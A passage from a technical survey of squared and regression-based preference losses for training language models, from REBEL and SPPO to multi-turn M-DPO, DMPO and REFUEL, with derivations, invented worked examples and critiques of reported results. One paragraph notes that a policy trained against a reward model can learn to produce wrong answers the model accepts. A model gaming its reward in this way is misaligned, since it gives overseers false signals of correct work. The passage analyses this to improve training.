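| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not tested |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Iterative DPO is the most useful comparison, and REBEL beat it by 7 to 8 points. But the paper's formula for iterative DPO puts the sign of the reward difference outside the logarithm, so when y' wins, the gradient does not shrink as the gap widens. This is probably a misprint, but if the code followed the formula, the comparison was unfair to iterative DPO. REBEL's lead over PPO nearly disappeared at 6.9 billion parameters, where Gao and colleagues took the PPO figure from another study.

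These runs also subtracted γ·log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)] from each reward, where π_0 is the supervised model and γ = 0.05. This gives π_0 a weight of ηγ in each round's reference. By the earlier result for repeated rounds, the long-run regularisation strength is γ, and η sets only the step size.

A second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and paired the best and worst of five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. DPO trained on the same pairs as REBEL's first round.

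| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3 | 41.8 | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0 | 48.5 | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7 | 48.1 | 30.0 |

Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's first-round advantage over DPO to its use of the size of the reward difference. The advantage is clear only on the length-controlled measure, and the experiment changed both the shape of the loss and the target. Also training with IPO on the same pairs would have separated the effects of these two changes.

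The values of η complicate the explanation further. They were 1,000,000 in the first round, 10,000 in the second and 100 in the third. A reward difference of 0.01 then sets a first-round target gap of 10,000, which no policy could reach. With h/η close to zero, the gradient is roughly

−(2/η)·[r(x, y) − r(x, y')]·∇h

so each pair pushes with a constant force proportional to its reward difference. The difference acts as a weight rather than a target, and the learning rate and the number of steps limit the drift.

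### Win rates and distilled rewards as targets

Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) regresses the log-ratio of a single response on its win rate against the current policy. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out the algorithm, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, a preference model estimates their win rates, and training minimises

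(log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − η·[p(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])²

A response that wins 80% of its comparisons therefore has a target of 0.3η. SPPO has no second response to cancel log Z(x), so it replaces that term with the constant η/2. A policy's average win rate against itself is 1/2, so this constant is accurate when η is small and too low when η is large. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced the method and reports better results than DPO and IPO on several chat benchmarks, but from training on only one dataset. It acknowledges that a constant helps only when it is close to the true value. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the win rate's distance from 1/2 is uncalibrated, and scales it by how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

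INPO, another self-play method, still trains on pairs of responses. Its reference is a weighted mixture of the original model and the current policy, and its underlying target is the difference between the two responses' win rates against the current policy. It replaces that difference with a fixed margin by the same argument as IPO. This avoids estimating win rates, but it treats narrow and clear wins alike in any single pair.

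Like REBEL, the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues regresses τh on the difference between a reward model's scores, but it takes its pairs from a fixed dataset and never changes the reference. Rho's adaptive method also uses a reward model, but only to weight the DPO loss.

### Squared losses for reasoning

Rewards for mathematics and code usually come from checking the answer, so they are 0 or 1. Under REBEL, a pair with one right and one wrong answer has a target gap of η, and any other pair has a target gap of zero.

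In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested REBEL on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B. REBEL scored 74.6% on the 500 questions of MATH500, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers and reinforces those that score above the group's average. REBEL took 14.7 hours, while GRPO took 20.2. However, REBEL processes both responses at once, which used 99% of the available memory, and it ran out of memory when responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long.

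Other methods process one response at a time and have to supply a value for log Z(x). They all start from the equation

τ·log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − τ·log Z(x)

and penalise the squared difference between the left-hand side and some estimate of the right. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, used the average reward of a group of responses as the estimate of τ·log Z(x). Brantley and colleagues' method, A*-PO, estimates it in advance from samples of the original model. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, propose OAPL, which estimates it from whatever older copy of the policy is generating the data.

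| Method | Target for τ·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] | Reference | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Reward minus the group's mean reward | Copy of the policy from the start of the iteration | The reference |
| A*-PO | Reward minus an estimate of τ·log Z from 8 samples | Original model, never updated | Current policy, one response per prompt |
| OAPL | Reward minus an estimate of τ·log Z from the group | Generating copy, updated every 50 steps or more | The reference |

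The mean reward is a poor approximation to τ·log Z(x) when τ is small, but it can still be the better choice. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that using the mean is equivalent to adding a χ² divergence penalty alongside the KL penalty. The χ² divergence is the average squared relative change in a response's probability, so it penalises large increases heavily. If a policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time and τ is 0.1, the exact KL-regularised step raises this to 99.96%, while minimising the loss with the mean reward raises it to about 75%. The same analysis covers SPPO, because its constant of 1/2 is the mean win rate.

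Estimation error gives another reason to prefer the mean. Suppose τ is 0.1, and the mean reward or log Z for a wrong answer is estimated from the 15 other responses in its group. If none of them is right, the target log-ratio is 0 under both methods. If one is right, the target is −0.7 with the mean reward and −7.3 with the estimated log Z. A single lucky answer can thus shift the targets for all the wrong answers far more when log Z is used. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, training with the estimated log Z was highly unstable and could collapse.

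Their version of the Kimi loss averaged 19.6% on two years of the AIME mathematics competition with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 13.8% for GRPO, when both reused each batch of samples for 16 updates. With a mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion parameters, it reached 44.0%, compared with 32.2% for GRPO, but only matched GSPO, a variant of GRPO designed for such models. On the smaller model, setting τ to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 gave 19.6%, 17.6% and 19.6%, so differences of 2 points are probably noise.

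A*-PO and OAPL use a large τ to estimate log Z and a much smaller one in the loss, which makes their targets less exact than the derivation suggests. Brantley and colleagues used 0.5 for the estimate and 0.001 in the loss. If half of the eight samples are correct, the target log-ratio for a correct answer is 283, whereas using 0.001 for both would give 0.69. As with REBEL's very large η, training stops long before it reaches such a target. A*-PO still performed well, scoring 76.2% on MATH500 in 11 hours, though with 500 questions its 1.6-point lead over REBEL is within the margin of error.

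In OAPL, the reference is the model that wrote the responses, and its probabilities are those reported by the generation software. The source of the probabilities matters because training and generation software can give different log-probabilities for the same text, even with identical weights. The interval between hard updates, K, was 50 or 100 steps for mathematics and about 400 for code. Ritter and colleagues discard all stored responses at each update so that every estimate of log Z comes from one sampling policy.

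OAPL beat GRPO on three mathematics competitions, and its answers stayed more varied. On code, it matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, an open model trained from the same starting point with a form of GRPO. OAPL's training used about 200,000 generated responses, compared with 650,000 for DeepCoder. The code result comes from the best of four checkpoints, chosen by their scores on the test itself, which slightly favours OAPL. OAPL has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so repeated updates weaken that model's influence, as they do in IPO.

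Ritter and colleagues also list AGRO, Kimi K2 and REFUEL (which extends REBEL to conversations) as methods with squared losses. The best baseline is still unsettled. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) finds that the target policy of such losses is sensitive to how the rewards are centred, and that adding a constant to the mean-centred reward makes training more robust.

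### Errors in the reward model

An error in a score matters under IPO only if it reverses the order of two responses, whereas under REBEL every error in the reward difference moves the target gap by η times its size. At η = 10, overrating one response by 0.3 adds 3 to the target gap, which multiplies the odds in that response's favour by about 20.

Reward errors that are the same for both responses to a prompt cancel, and random errors average out, but a consistent bias, such as extra reward for length, remains. If the model fits its targets exactly in every round and γ is zero, the bias adds the same amount to the gap each time. In the Llama runs, Arena-Hard scores fell after the first round while AlpacaEval scores rose. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the prompts, but overfitting to the reward model would produce much the same pattern.

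Automatic checking reduces the problem but does not remove it. In spot checks of mathematics answers, Kimi Team and colleagues found that a conventional reward model was right 84.4% of the time and one that reasoned before judging was right 98.5%. If the mistakes were random and equally common on right and wrong answers, the first model would shrink the average reward difference from 1 to 0.69, which has the same effect as a smaller η. But a policy trained against the model can learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer the model accepts, and then the mistakes are no longer random.

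REBEL also lacks IPO's built-in limit on the gap. Scores between 0 and 1 restore a limit, because no target can then exceed η. Many reward models don't keep their scores within such a range, and multiplying all their scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying η by ten. A value of η chosen for one reward model therefore can't safely be reused with another. For a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, engineers can check the scale on held-out human comparisons, where people should prefer a response scored one unit higher about 73% of the time.

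*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a model's users may have different preferences from the people who supplied the data. Its method, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst average loss over all data distributions within a set distance of the observed one. With KL divergence as the distance, it gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, whereas with Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, it penalises large gradients.

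Sahu and Wells prove that if rewards and log-probabilities are both linear in known features, the squared error in the policy's parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of pairs. They also report that their method did better than earlier robust methods when the mix of preferences changed between training and testing.

This robustness doesn't extend to bad scores. The KL version weights each pair by exp(loss/λ), where a smaller λ means more caution. At λ = 4, a pair that misses its target by 3 gets about seven times the weight of a pair that misses by 1. If the larger miss comes from a faulty score, the method gives that error extra weight, and the noise no longer averages out.

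## Applying the loss to a whole multi-step trajectory

The losses so far compare texts that a model wrote without interruption. An agent works in turns, and a tool or user adds text between them. The squared loss extends to these exchanges with one change to the code, but the result is exact only if the tool's or user's replies are predictable.

### Turns, replies and states

Suppose a prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 100, and the model can run Python. The model writes a program, and the interpreter replies with an error message. The model corrects the program, the interpreter prints 1060, and the model states the answer. The whole exchange is a trajectory:

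ξ = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3)

Each a_t is one of the model's turns, and each o_t is a reply from the environment. The state s_t is everything that comes before turn t, so s_2 holds the prompt, the first program and the error message.

The probability of a trajectory with T turns is a product in which the two sides alternate:

P_π(ξ|x) = π(a_1|s_1)·P(o_1|s_1, a_1)·π(a_2|s_2)· … ·π(a_T|s_T)

Engineers rarely know the environment's probabilities P(o_t|s_t, a_t), but they don't need them. The interpreter responds to the program, whichever model wrote it, so the same factors appear under the reference policy and cancel in the ratio:

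log[P_π(ξ|x)/P_ref(ξ|x)] = Σ_t log[π(a_t|s_t)/π_ref(a_t|s_t)]

Let d_t stand for one turn's log-ratio. The log-ratio gap between two trajectories for the same prompt is then

h = Σ_t d_t(ξ_w) − Σ_t d_t(ξ_l)

This sum covers only the model's turns. A language model also assigns a probability to every token of the interpreter's output, so code that sums over the whole sequence includes those tokens too. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, exclude them by setting the label of every user or tool token to −100, which masks its log-probability in the loss. The masked tokens remain in the model's context.

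Without a mask on tool output, the policy can lower the loss by changing how it predicts that output. If a losing trajectory contains a 300-token error message and training lowers each token's log-probability by 0.02, the gap between the winning and losing trajectories widens by 6. That exceeds a target margin of 5, even though the probabilities of the model's own turns haven't changed.

### The deterministic condition

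The environment's terms cancel in any environment. Whether a loss on h leads to the right policy is a separate matter, and Xiong and colleagues settle it by solving the RLHF objective with a KL penalty at every turn:

maximise over π: E[u(ξ)] − τ·E[Σ_t KL(π(·|s_t) ‖ π_ref(·|s_t))]

Here u(ξ) is the reward for the whole trajectory, such as 1 for a correct final answer. They work backwards from the last turn, which is an ordinary single-response problem with the usual closed form. Its normalising constant gives the value of the state before it:

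V(s_t) = τ·log E[exp(Q(s_t, a)/τ)], with a drawn from π_ref

For the last turn, Q is the reward u. For an earlier turn, it is the average of V(s_(t+1)) over the possible replies. The optimal policy satisfies τ·d_t = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t) at every turn, and adding up the turns gives

u(ξ) = τ·Σ_t d_t + V(x) + Σ_(t<T) [V(s_(t+1)) − average of V(s_(t+1)) over the replies]

V(x) is the same for both trajectories and cancels, as Z(x) did in DPO. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better the replies were than the average reply. In a deterministic environment, where the same history always brings the same reply, there is no luck, and the difference in reward is exactly τh. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the multi-turn DPO loss, M-DPO:

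L_M-DPO = −log σ(τh)

Xiong and colleagues derive a second loss, M-KTO, for trajectories that don't come in pairs. It extends KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad. M-KTO pushes τ·Σ_t d_t above a baseline for good trajectories and below it for bad ones. The baseline is based on the policy's average KL divergence from the reference.

A code interpreter usually meets the deterministic condition. Small amounts of randomness have little effect, because with probability at least 0.9 the luck term is no more than four times the square root of the summed variances of V. A human user can be far from deterministic.

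Suppose a user is equally likely to be satisfied or annoyed, whatever the model writes, and the model then closes with one of two equally good messages. In every pair, the winner is the conversation with the satisfied user. To bring all pairs to a margin of 5, satisfied conversations would have to become 148 times as likely relative to annoyed ones, so that 99.3% of users were satisfied. No policy can produce this ideal distribution over trajectories, because the model's messages don't affect whether the user is satisfied.

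The loss then distorts the turns that the policy does control. If the reference writes the two closing messages equally often, the squared loss is lowest when the policy, after an annoyed reply, writes one of them, no matter which, 99.7% of the time. Favouring one message this heavily lowers the average log-ratio of the closing messages in the losing conversations, which cuts the average loss from 25 to 16 without making any user happier.

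Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck and using that estimate as a margin for each pair, but they leave this to later work. "Training turn by turn from a shared starting point" covers methods for random replies.

### The squared loss over trajectories

The IPO derivation carries over with ξ in the place of y. The objective is

maximise over π: p(P_π ≻ μ) − τ·KL(P_π ‖ P_ref)

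where μ now produces whole trajectories. The KL divergence between the trajectory distributions equals the expected sum of the per-turn divergences, because the environment's factors cancel again. If the environment is deterministic, the model's turns fix the entire trajectory, so some policy can produce any distribution over the possible trajectories. The closed form is therefore attainable:

P*(ξ|x) ∝ P_ref(ξ|x)·exp(w(ξ)/τ)

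where w(ξ) is the trajectory's average win rate against μ. The remaining steps don't depend on what kind of object the policy generates, and they end in

L = (Σ_t d_t(ξ_w) − Σ_t d_t(ξ_l) − 1/(2τ))²

Replacing win rates with a single preference label still requires drawing the two runs independently from μ. Agent datasets usually violate this requirement by pairing a successful run with a failed one. This doesn't change the target if preferences depend only on success. Suppose a share q of runs succeed and a coin toss settles ties. A successful run then wins 1 − q/2 of its comparisons with runs drawn from μ, and a failed run wins (1 − q)/2. The difference is 1/2 for every q, so the target gap between a success and a failure is 1/(2τ) whether the runs are drawn independently or paired by outcome.

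The exact solution thus multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/(2τ)). If the reference succeeds on a prompt 40% of the time, a margin 1/(2τ) of 1 raises the rate to 64%, and a margin of 5 raises it to 99%.

There is little evidence on how this loss performs. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*, Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) write the IPO gap as a sum over the steps of two trajectories and derive the optimal policy, also assuming deterministic transitions. But in their experiments, they train with IPO on single messages. An agent based on Llama 3 8B joins a simulated group working on a logic puzzle and prompts the participants to reconsider.

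Groups with the IPO agent solved 35.2% of the puzzles, compared with 41.8% for DPO. The reported standard errors of about 1 point would require more than 2,000 independent trials. There were only 50 dialogues, which gives a standard error of about 7 points, so the difference is well within chance. A second squared loss, which adds another log-ratio gap to the first, reached 48.5%, so the results give no reason to attribute IPO's lower score to the squared shape.

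*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses IPO and DPO as offline baselines for learning from trajectory comparisons. Its own method, which also collects new comparisons online, outperformed both in two small benchmark environments, but the policies were not language models. Xiong and colleagues use logistic or KTO losses, as does all the agent-training work described below. Anyone who trains an agent with the squared loss over whole trajectories is relying on the derivation and on single-response results.

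### Two trajectories with three turns each

In this example, the exchange about primes is the winner. In the losing trajectory, the model first writes a function that tests whether a number is prime and checks it on 97, which works. In its second turn it mistakenly sums the primes below 90, and the interpreter prints 963. In its third turn it gives 963 as the answer. The table shows invented log-ratios partway through training.

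| | Winning trajectory | Losing trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reply 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Turn 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Reply 2 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Turn 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over the turns | 2 | −1 |
| Sum over turns and replies | 2.5 | −3.5 |

With the replies masked, h is 2 − (−1) = 3. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so the loss is 4 and its slope with respect to h is −4. The next training step raises the log-probability of the winner's turns and lowers that of the loser's turns.

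Without the mask, h is 6 and the slope is +2. The pair now appears to be past its target, so the next step lowers the probability of the winner's turns and raises that of the loser's. Under DPO, the same bug would only weaken the update. Masking errors therefore do more damage under the squared loss, because they can reverse the direction of the update.

### Margin and trajectory length

The target margin applies to the total gap between the two trajectories, however many turns contribute to it. If the trajectories are equally long and every turn's log-probability moves by the same amount, up in the winner and down in the loser, then the more turns there are, the less each one has to move to reach the target.

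| Turns in each trajectory | Change per turn for a margin of 5 | Factor on each turn's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| 30 | 0.083 | 1.09 |

In theory this is correct, because the objective concerns the odds between whole trajectories, and 30 small changes shift those odds as far as 3 large ones. In practice, long trajectories also accumulate changes unrelated to the label. If each turn's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap between the two trajectories in a pair has a standard deviation of 1.2 when each has 3 turns and 3.9 when each has 30. Many of the long pairs would then overshoot the target or fall far short of it by chance.

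Rho's objection to giving every pair the same target is stronger here, since a dataset may mix runs of very different lengths. Dividing by the number of turns changes the total gap required. If both trajectories have 30 turns, a margin of 5 per turn means a total gap of 150. An engineer who normalises by length therefore needs a new τ, as with averaging over tokens.

When the losing trajectory is much longer than the winning one, the policy can also nearly reach its target margin without becoming more likely to write the winning turns. If the winner has 3 turns and the loser has 30, lowering the log-probability of each losing turn by 0.15 contributes 4.5 of the required margin of 5.

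### Credit for individual turns

Each turn has the same weight in h. In the example about primes, training therefore lowers the probability of the losing trajectory's sound first turn as strongly as it lowers the probability of the mistake in the second turn. It also raises the probability of the winning trajectory's first program, which had a bug.

Averaging over many pairs corrects some of this. If both trajectories begin with the same turn, that turn's log-ratios cancel. If a sound first step leads to success 60% of the time, training raises its probability in about 60% of its pairs and lowers it in the other 40%. Counting each increase as +1 and each decrease as −1, the average is 0.2, which is in the right direction but takes about 100 runs through that step to be two standard errors from zero. Xiong and colleagues sampled 30 trajectories per prompt, so training has to combine evidence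 from similar steps on other prompts.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) describes a trade-off between trajectory-level pairs, which give stable but coarse feedback, and single-step pairs, which give focused feedback that may be noisy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, reports that pairing whole trajectories lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. The figure comes from work on another method, TGPO, so it may not apply to other agents.

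Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, keep trajectory-level pairs but weight the turns unequally. Their loss, DMPO, comes from an objective that penalises changes in how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there, instead of changes in the policy at each state. It discounts later turns by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and normalises each trajectory's reward by its discounted length. In the logistic loss, the log-ratio of turn t then has the weight

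φ(t, T) = (γ^(t−1) − γ^T)/(1 − γ^T)

| γ | Weights in a 3-turn trajectory | Total weight, 3 turns | Total weight, 30 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.43, 0.14 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.63, 0.30 | 1.9 | 8.7 |
| 0.99 | 1, 0.66, 0.33 | 2.0 | 14.7 |
| No weighting | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 30 |

A small γ nearly removes the advantage of length, but it gives almost no weight to most of a long trajectory. A γ near 1 keeps the later turns in the loss, but also keeps much of the length effect. The weights also favour early turns whether or not those turns decided the outcome, so DMPO doesn't identify which turn was the mistake. In the example, it would still lower the probability of the sound first turn, and more strongly than that of the error that followed.

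In a deterministic environment, DPO's normalising constant cancels over several turns, as Xiong and colleagues' sum shows. Shi and colleagues argue that it can't cancel because it depends on the state, and they give this as the reason for their new objective, DMPO. They concede that their ideal solution may be unattainable, since each state contains the whole history, and call the loss a good approximation. The case for DMPO therefore depends on its results.

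The experiments covered simulated shopping (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). With Llama 2 7B and filtered data, the method's average reward on WebShop was 0.701, compared with 0.698 for ETO, which trains with DPO on whole trajectories over several rounds. On ScienceWorld, it scored 0.724 against ETO's 0.685 on familiar kinds of task, and 0.617 against 0.611 on new ones. The hyperparameter search covered ten values of γ, a setting that DPO lacks, so the smaller differences are weak evidence that the method is better.

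A clearer result is that as losing trajectories full of repeated actions or meaningless words became longer, DPO's performance fell quickly while DMPO's held up. The best γ was smaller for this data than for filtered data.

The same weights could also be used in the squared loss. With γ = 0.5, the gap in the example would be 1.86 instead of 3. But a margin on the weighted sum would no longer determine the odds between two trajectories, so τ would need to be tuned from scratch.

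### Mathematics with a code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues trained four models to solve mathematics problems with Python, allowing up to six turns per problem. In each of three rounds, each model attempted about 20,000 new prompts 30 times each. The researchers checked the final answers and paired a random correct attempt with a random incorrect one. They discarded solutions that gave the right answer straight after an error message, because the model had probably memorised the answer. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and then on MATH, which is harder.

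| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO without masking | M-DPO | M-KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

M-DPO beat the unmasked version by 1 to 2.5 points in all eight comparisons. The standard error of a difference on MATH is about 1 point, so no single comparison is decisive, but the eight together are good evidence that masking helps. The comparison is fair only if both versions used the reference policy in the same way, because the reference policy affected scores by a similar amount.

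In the main runs, the previous round's policy became the new reference. Xiong and colleagues tested this choice on Gemma 1.1.

| Reference | τ | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated each round | 0.01 | 81.7 | 50.1 |
| Updated each round | 0.1 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Updated each round | 0.5 | 82.8 | 49.7 |
| Original model | 0.1 | 79.9 | 48.0 |

They suspect that updating the reference helps because it lets the policy maximise reward with little restraint, which is reasonable when correct answers are easy to check. But three converged rounds with updates amount to one run with a fixed reference at a third of the τ, so a fixed reference at τ ≈ 0.03 would have been a fairer comparison than one at τ = 0.1. The smallest τ gave the largest gain in the first round but smaller gains later, apparently because the policy's outputs became less varied and made less useful pairs.

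More varied data also helped. The main runs took 20 attempts per prompt from the current model and 10 from the previous round's model. Taking all 30 from the current model lowered the MATH score from 51.2 to 49.5. Preference training raised the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts only when n was small. Beyond 16 attempts, all the models did about equally well, which suggests that training made solutions the model could already produce more likely instead of teaching it new ones.

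Adding a supervised loss on the winning trajectories, a common remedy when their probability falls, lowered the scores to 81.7 and 49.5. It helped only when the model had received very little supervised fine-tuning. Lowering the learning rate worked better here. At a rate of 0.000001, the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps, while 0.0000004 worked.

The method can't rank two correct solutions or two incorrect ones, because the labels record only whether the final answer was right. Xiong and colleagues also say it doesn't apply directly to agents that act in random environments or face opponents that adapt.

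### Coding and tool-using agents since 2025

*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies M-DPO and M-KTO to software repair. A trajectory counts as a win if its final code passes the unit tests. The paper's method, EntroPO, adds a reward for entropy. In the loss, this is equivalent to multiplying the reference's log-probabilities by a number below 1, here 0.91. If the reference writes one correct solution 100 times as often as another, the target ratio is still 100 under ordinary M-DPO but about 66 under EntroPO. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

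| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | EntroPO, DPO form | EntroPO, KTO form | KTO form, best of 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.0 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.8 | 49.8 | 51.6 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air 106B | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.5 | 58.7 |

In the last column, a separate selector chose among 16 attempts without access to the benchmark's results. On the 30-billion-parameter model, EntroPO also beat ordinary M-DPO, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. These results show that trajectory-level pairs can work on long tasks, though the largest model, which the researchers trained with a method that uses less memory, gained the least.

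Yu and colleagues name two limits: they trained only on a fixed dataset, and they tried no more than 16 attempts. Sequence length was another limit, because training sequences stopped at 18,000 tokens while the agent could use up to 131,072 when solving a problem, so the longest runs couldn't be used in full to compute the loss. The DPO form also has to process two trajectories per gradient, which is why most of the follow-up tests used the KTO form. The squared loss would need as much memory as DPO.

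In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train the planning module of a tool-using agent. They generate several runs per question and score each for correctness, deducting up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. They then pair the best run with the worst. When every run is correct, the pair differs only in efficiency, but IPO's fixed margin would be as large as for a pair with one right and one wrong answer. A target based on the score difference, as in REBEL, would avoid this.

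Their derivation reweights whole trajectories, although they model tool results and a verifier's verdicts as random, so the same problem arises as in the conversation with the random user. They report better results than GPT-4o and the reinforcement learning method Flow-GRPO on four benchmarks.

Truong and colleagues also object that a trajectory-level label gives every action the same credit. They instead match similar states in the two runs and apply a DPO loss to each matched pair of actions. But matched states usually have different histories and therefore different values V(s), which don't cancel as V(x) does for two trajectories from the same prompt.

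## Training turn by turn from a shared starting point

Engineers usually train chat models on conversations with a simpler method than a trajectory-level loss. They take recorded dialogues, treat everything before the model's last turn as one long prompt, and compare two versions of that turn. Any single-response loss then works unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues applied DPO to the HH dialogues in this way. But another model wrote the earlier turns, so the policy never trains on conversations shaped by its own turns, which it has to continue in use. This mismatch between the inputs in training and in use is called covariate shift.

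### How the mismatch grows

Suppose a tutoring model makes a small algebra mistake in its first turn. The student will probably object or get confused. If a more careful tutor produced the training dialogues, they contain few such moments, so the model has had little practice at recovering from them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, use an example like this and derive a bound on the damage. Let δ be the distance between the policy and the model behind the data at each turn, R the largest reward for any one turn, and T the number of turns. The total rewards of the two models can then differ by at most

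R·δ·T(T + 1)/2

The bound is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten. The quadratic growth requires a reward at every turn. If the only reward comes at the end, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the same argument gives a limit of RδT, which grows linearly. The bound covers both gains and losses, so it allows for large losses but doesn't show that they happen.

This problem first arose in imitation learning. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) recounts that a learner copying an expert soon reaches situations the expert never faced, and that the DAgger algorithm of 2011 dealt with this by training on the situations the learner reaches. The paper also describes an opposite risk, that a teacher model's guidance may be unreliable when the student it supervises wrote the whole history. A reward model could likewise be unreliable on conversations unlike those it was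 trained on.

### Deriving REFUEL

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, which applies REBEL's regression to one turn at a time, on conversations that the current policy has just produced.

Let π_n be the policy at the start of round n. Let Q_n(s, a) be the average final reward if the model writes turn a after history s and π_n then finishes the conversation. (The Q in the previous section assumed that an optimal policy would finish it.) After each history, the new policy solves

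maximise over π: E_π[Q_n(s, a)] − (1/η)·KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_n(·|s))

The solution has the familiar closed form:

π_(n+1)(a|s) = π_n(a|s)·exp(η·Q_n(s, a)) / Z(s)

For two responses a and a' to the same history, taking logarithms and subtracting gives

h/η = Q_n(s, a) − Q_n(s, a')

where h is the log-ratio gap of a over a' at this one turn, with π_n as the reference. The two responses need a shared history because Z(s) depends on the history and cancels only if both have the same one.

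Nobody knows Q_n, but finishing the conversation gives an estimate. If π_n continues from a to the end, the final reward u(ξ) is on average Q_n(s, a), by definition. Continuing from a' gives u(ξ') in the same way, so the difference between the two rewards is an unbiased estimate of the difference in future value. The loss is

L_REFUEL = (h/η − [u(ξ) − u(ξ')])²

As with REBEL, noise that averages to zero doesn't move the best gap.

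The argument holds even when the user is unpredictable. Q_n is an average over the user's possible replies, so a lucky reply only adds noise to the target. In the earlier example, the user was satisfied or annoyed at random, and the trajectory-level loss favoured one closing message for no good reason. REFUEL compares the two closing messages after the same reply, so both conversations earn the same reward and the target gap is zero. For the opening message, some pairs have a positive target and others a negative one, and these cancel on average.

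One round works as follows:

1. Draw a prompt, a conversation length T and a turn t between 1 and T.
2. Let π_n hold the whole conversation with the user or simulator. Its turn t is a, and the final conversation is ξ.
3. Go back to the history before turn t. Sample a second response a' from π_n and finish the conversation again to get ξ'.
4. Score both conversations with the reward model.
5. Repeat for all the prompts, then minimise the loss with π_n frozen.
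6. Make the result the new π_n and discard the old conversations.

Going back to an earlier point is called a reset. For text, a reset only requires giving the model the partial conversation as a prompt. If an agent has edited files or a database, those also need to be restored so that the two responses start from the same state.

Only the tokens of a and a' contribute to h. The later turns are used to measure the value of turn t, and the loss for that pair doesn't train them.

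### One turn with five pairs of rollouts

A rollout is a continuation of the conversation to its end. Suppose a user reports that a program fails. Response a asks for the error message, and response a' guesses at a fix. The table shows invented final rewards from five independent pairs of rollouts, with η = 10.

| Rollout pair | Reward after asking | Reward after guessing | Difference | Target gap |
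|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

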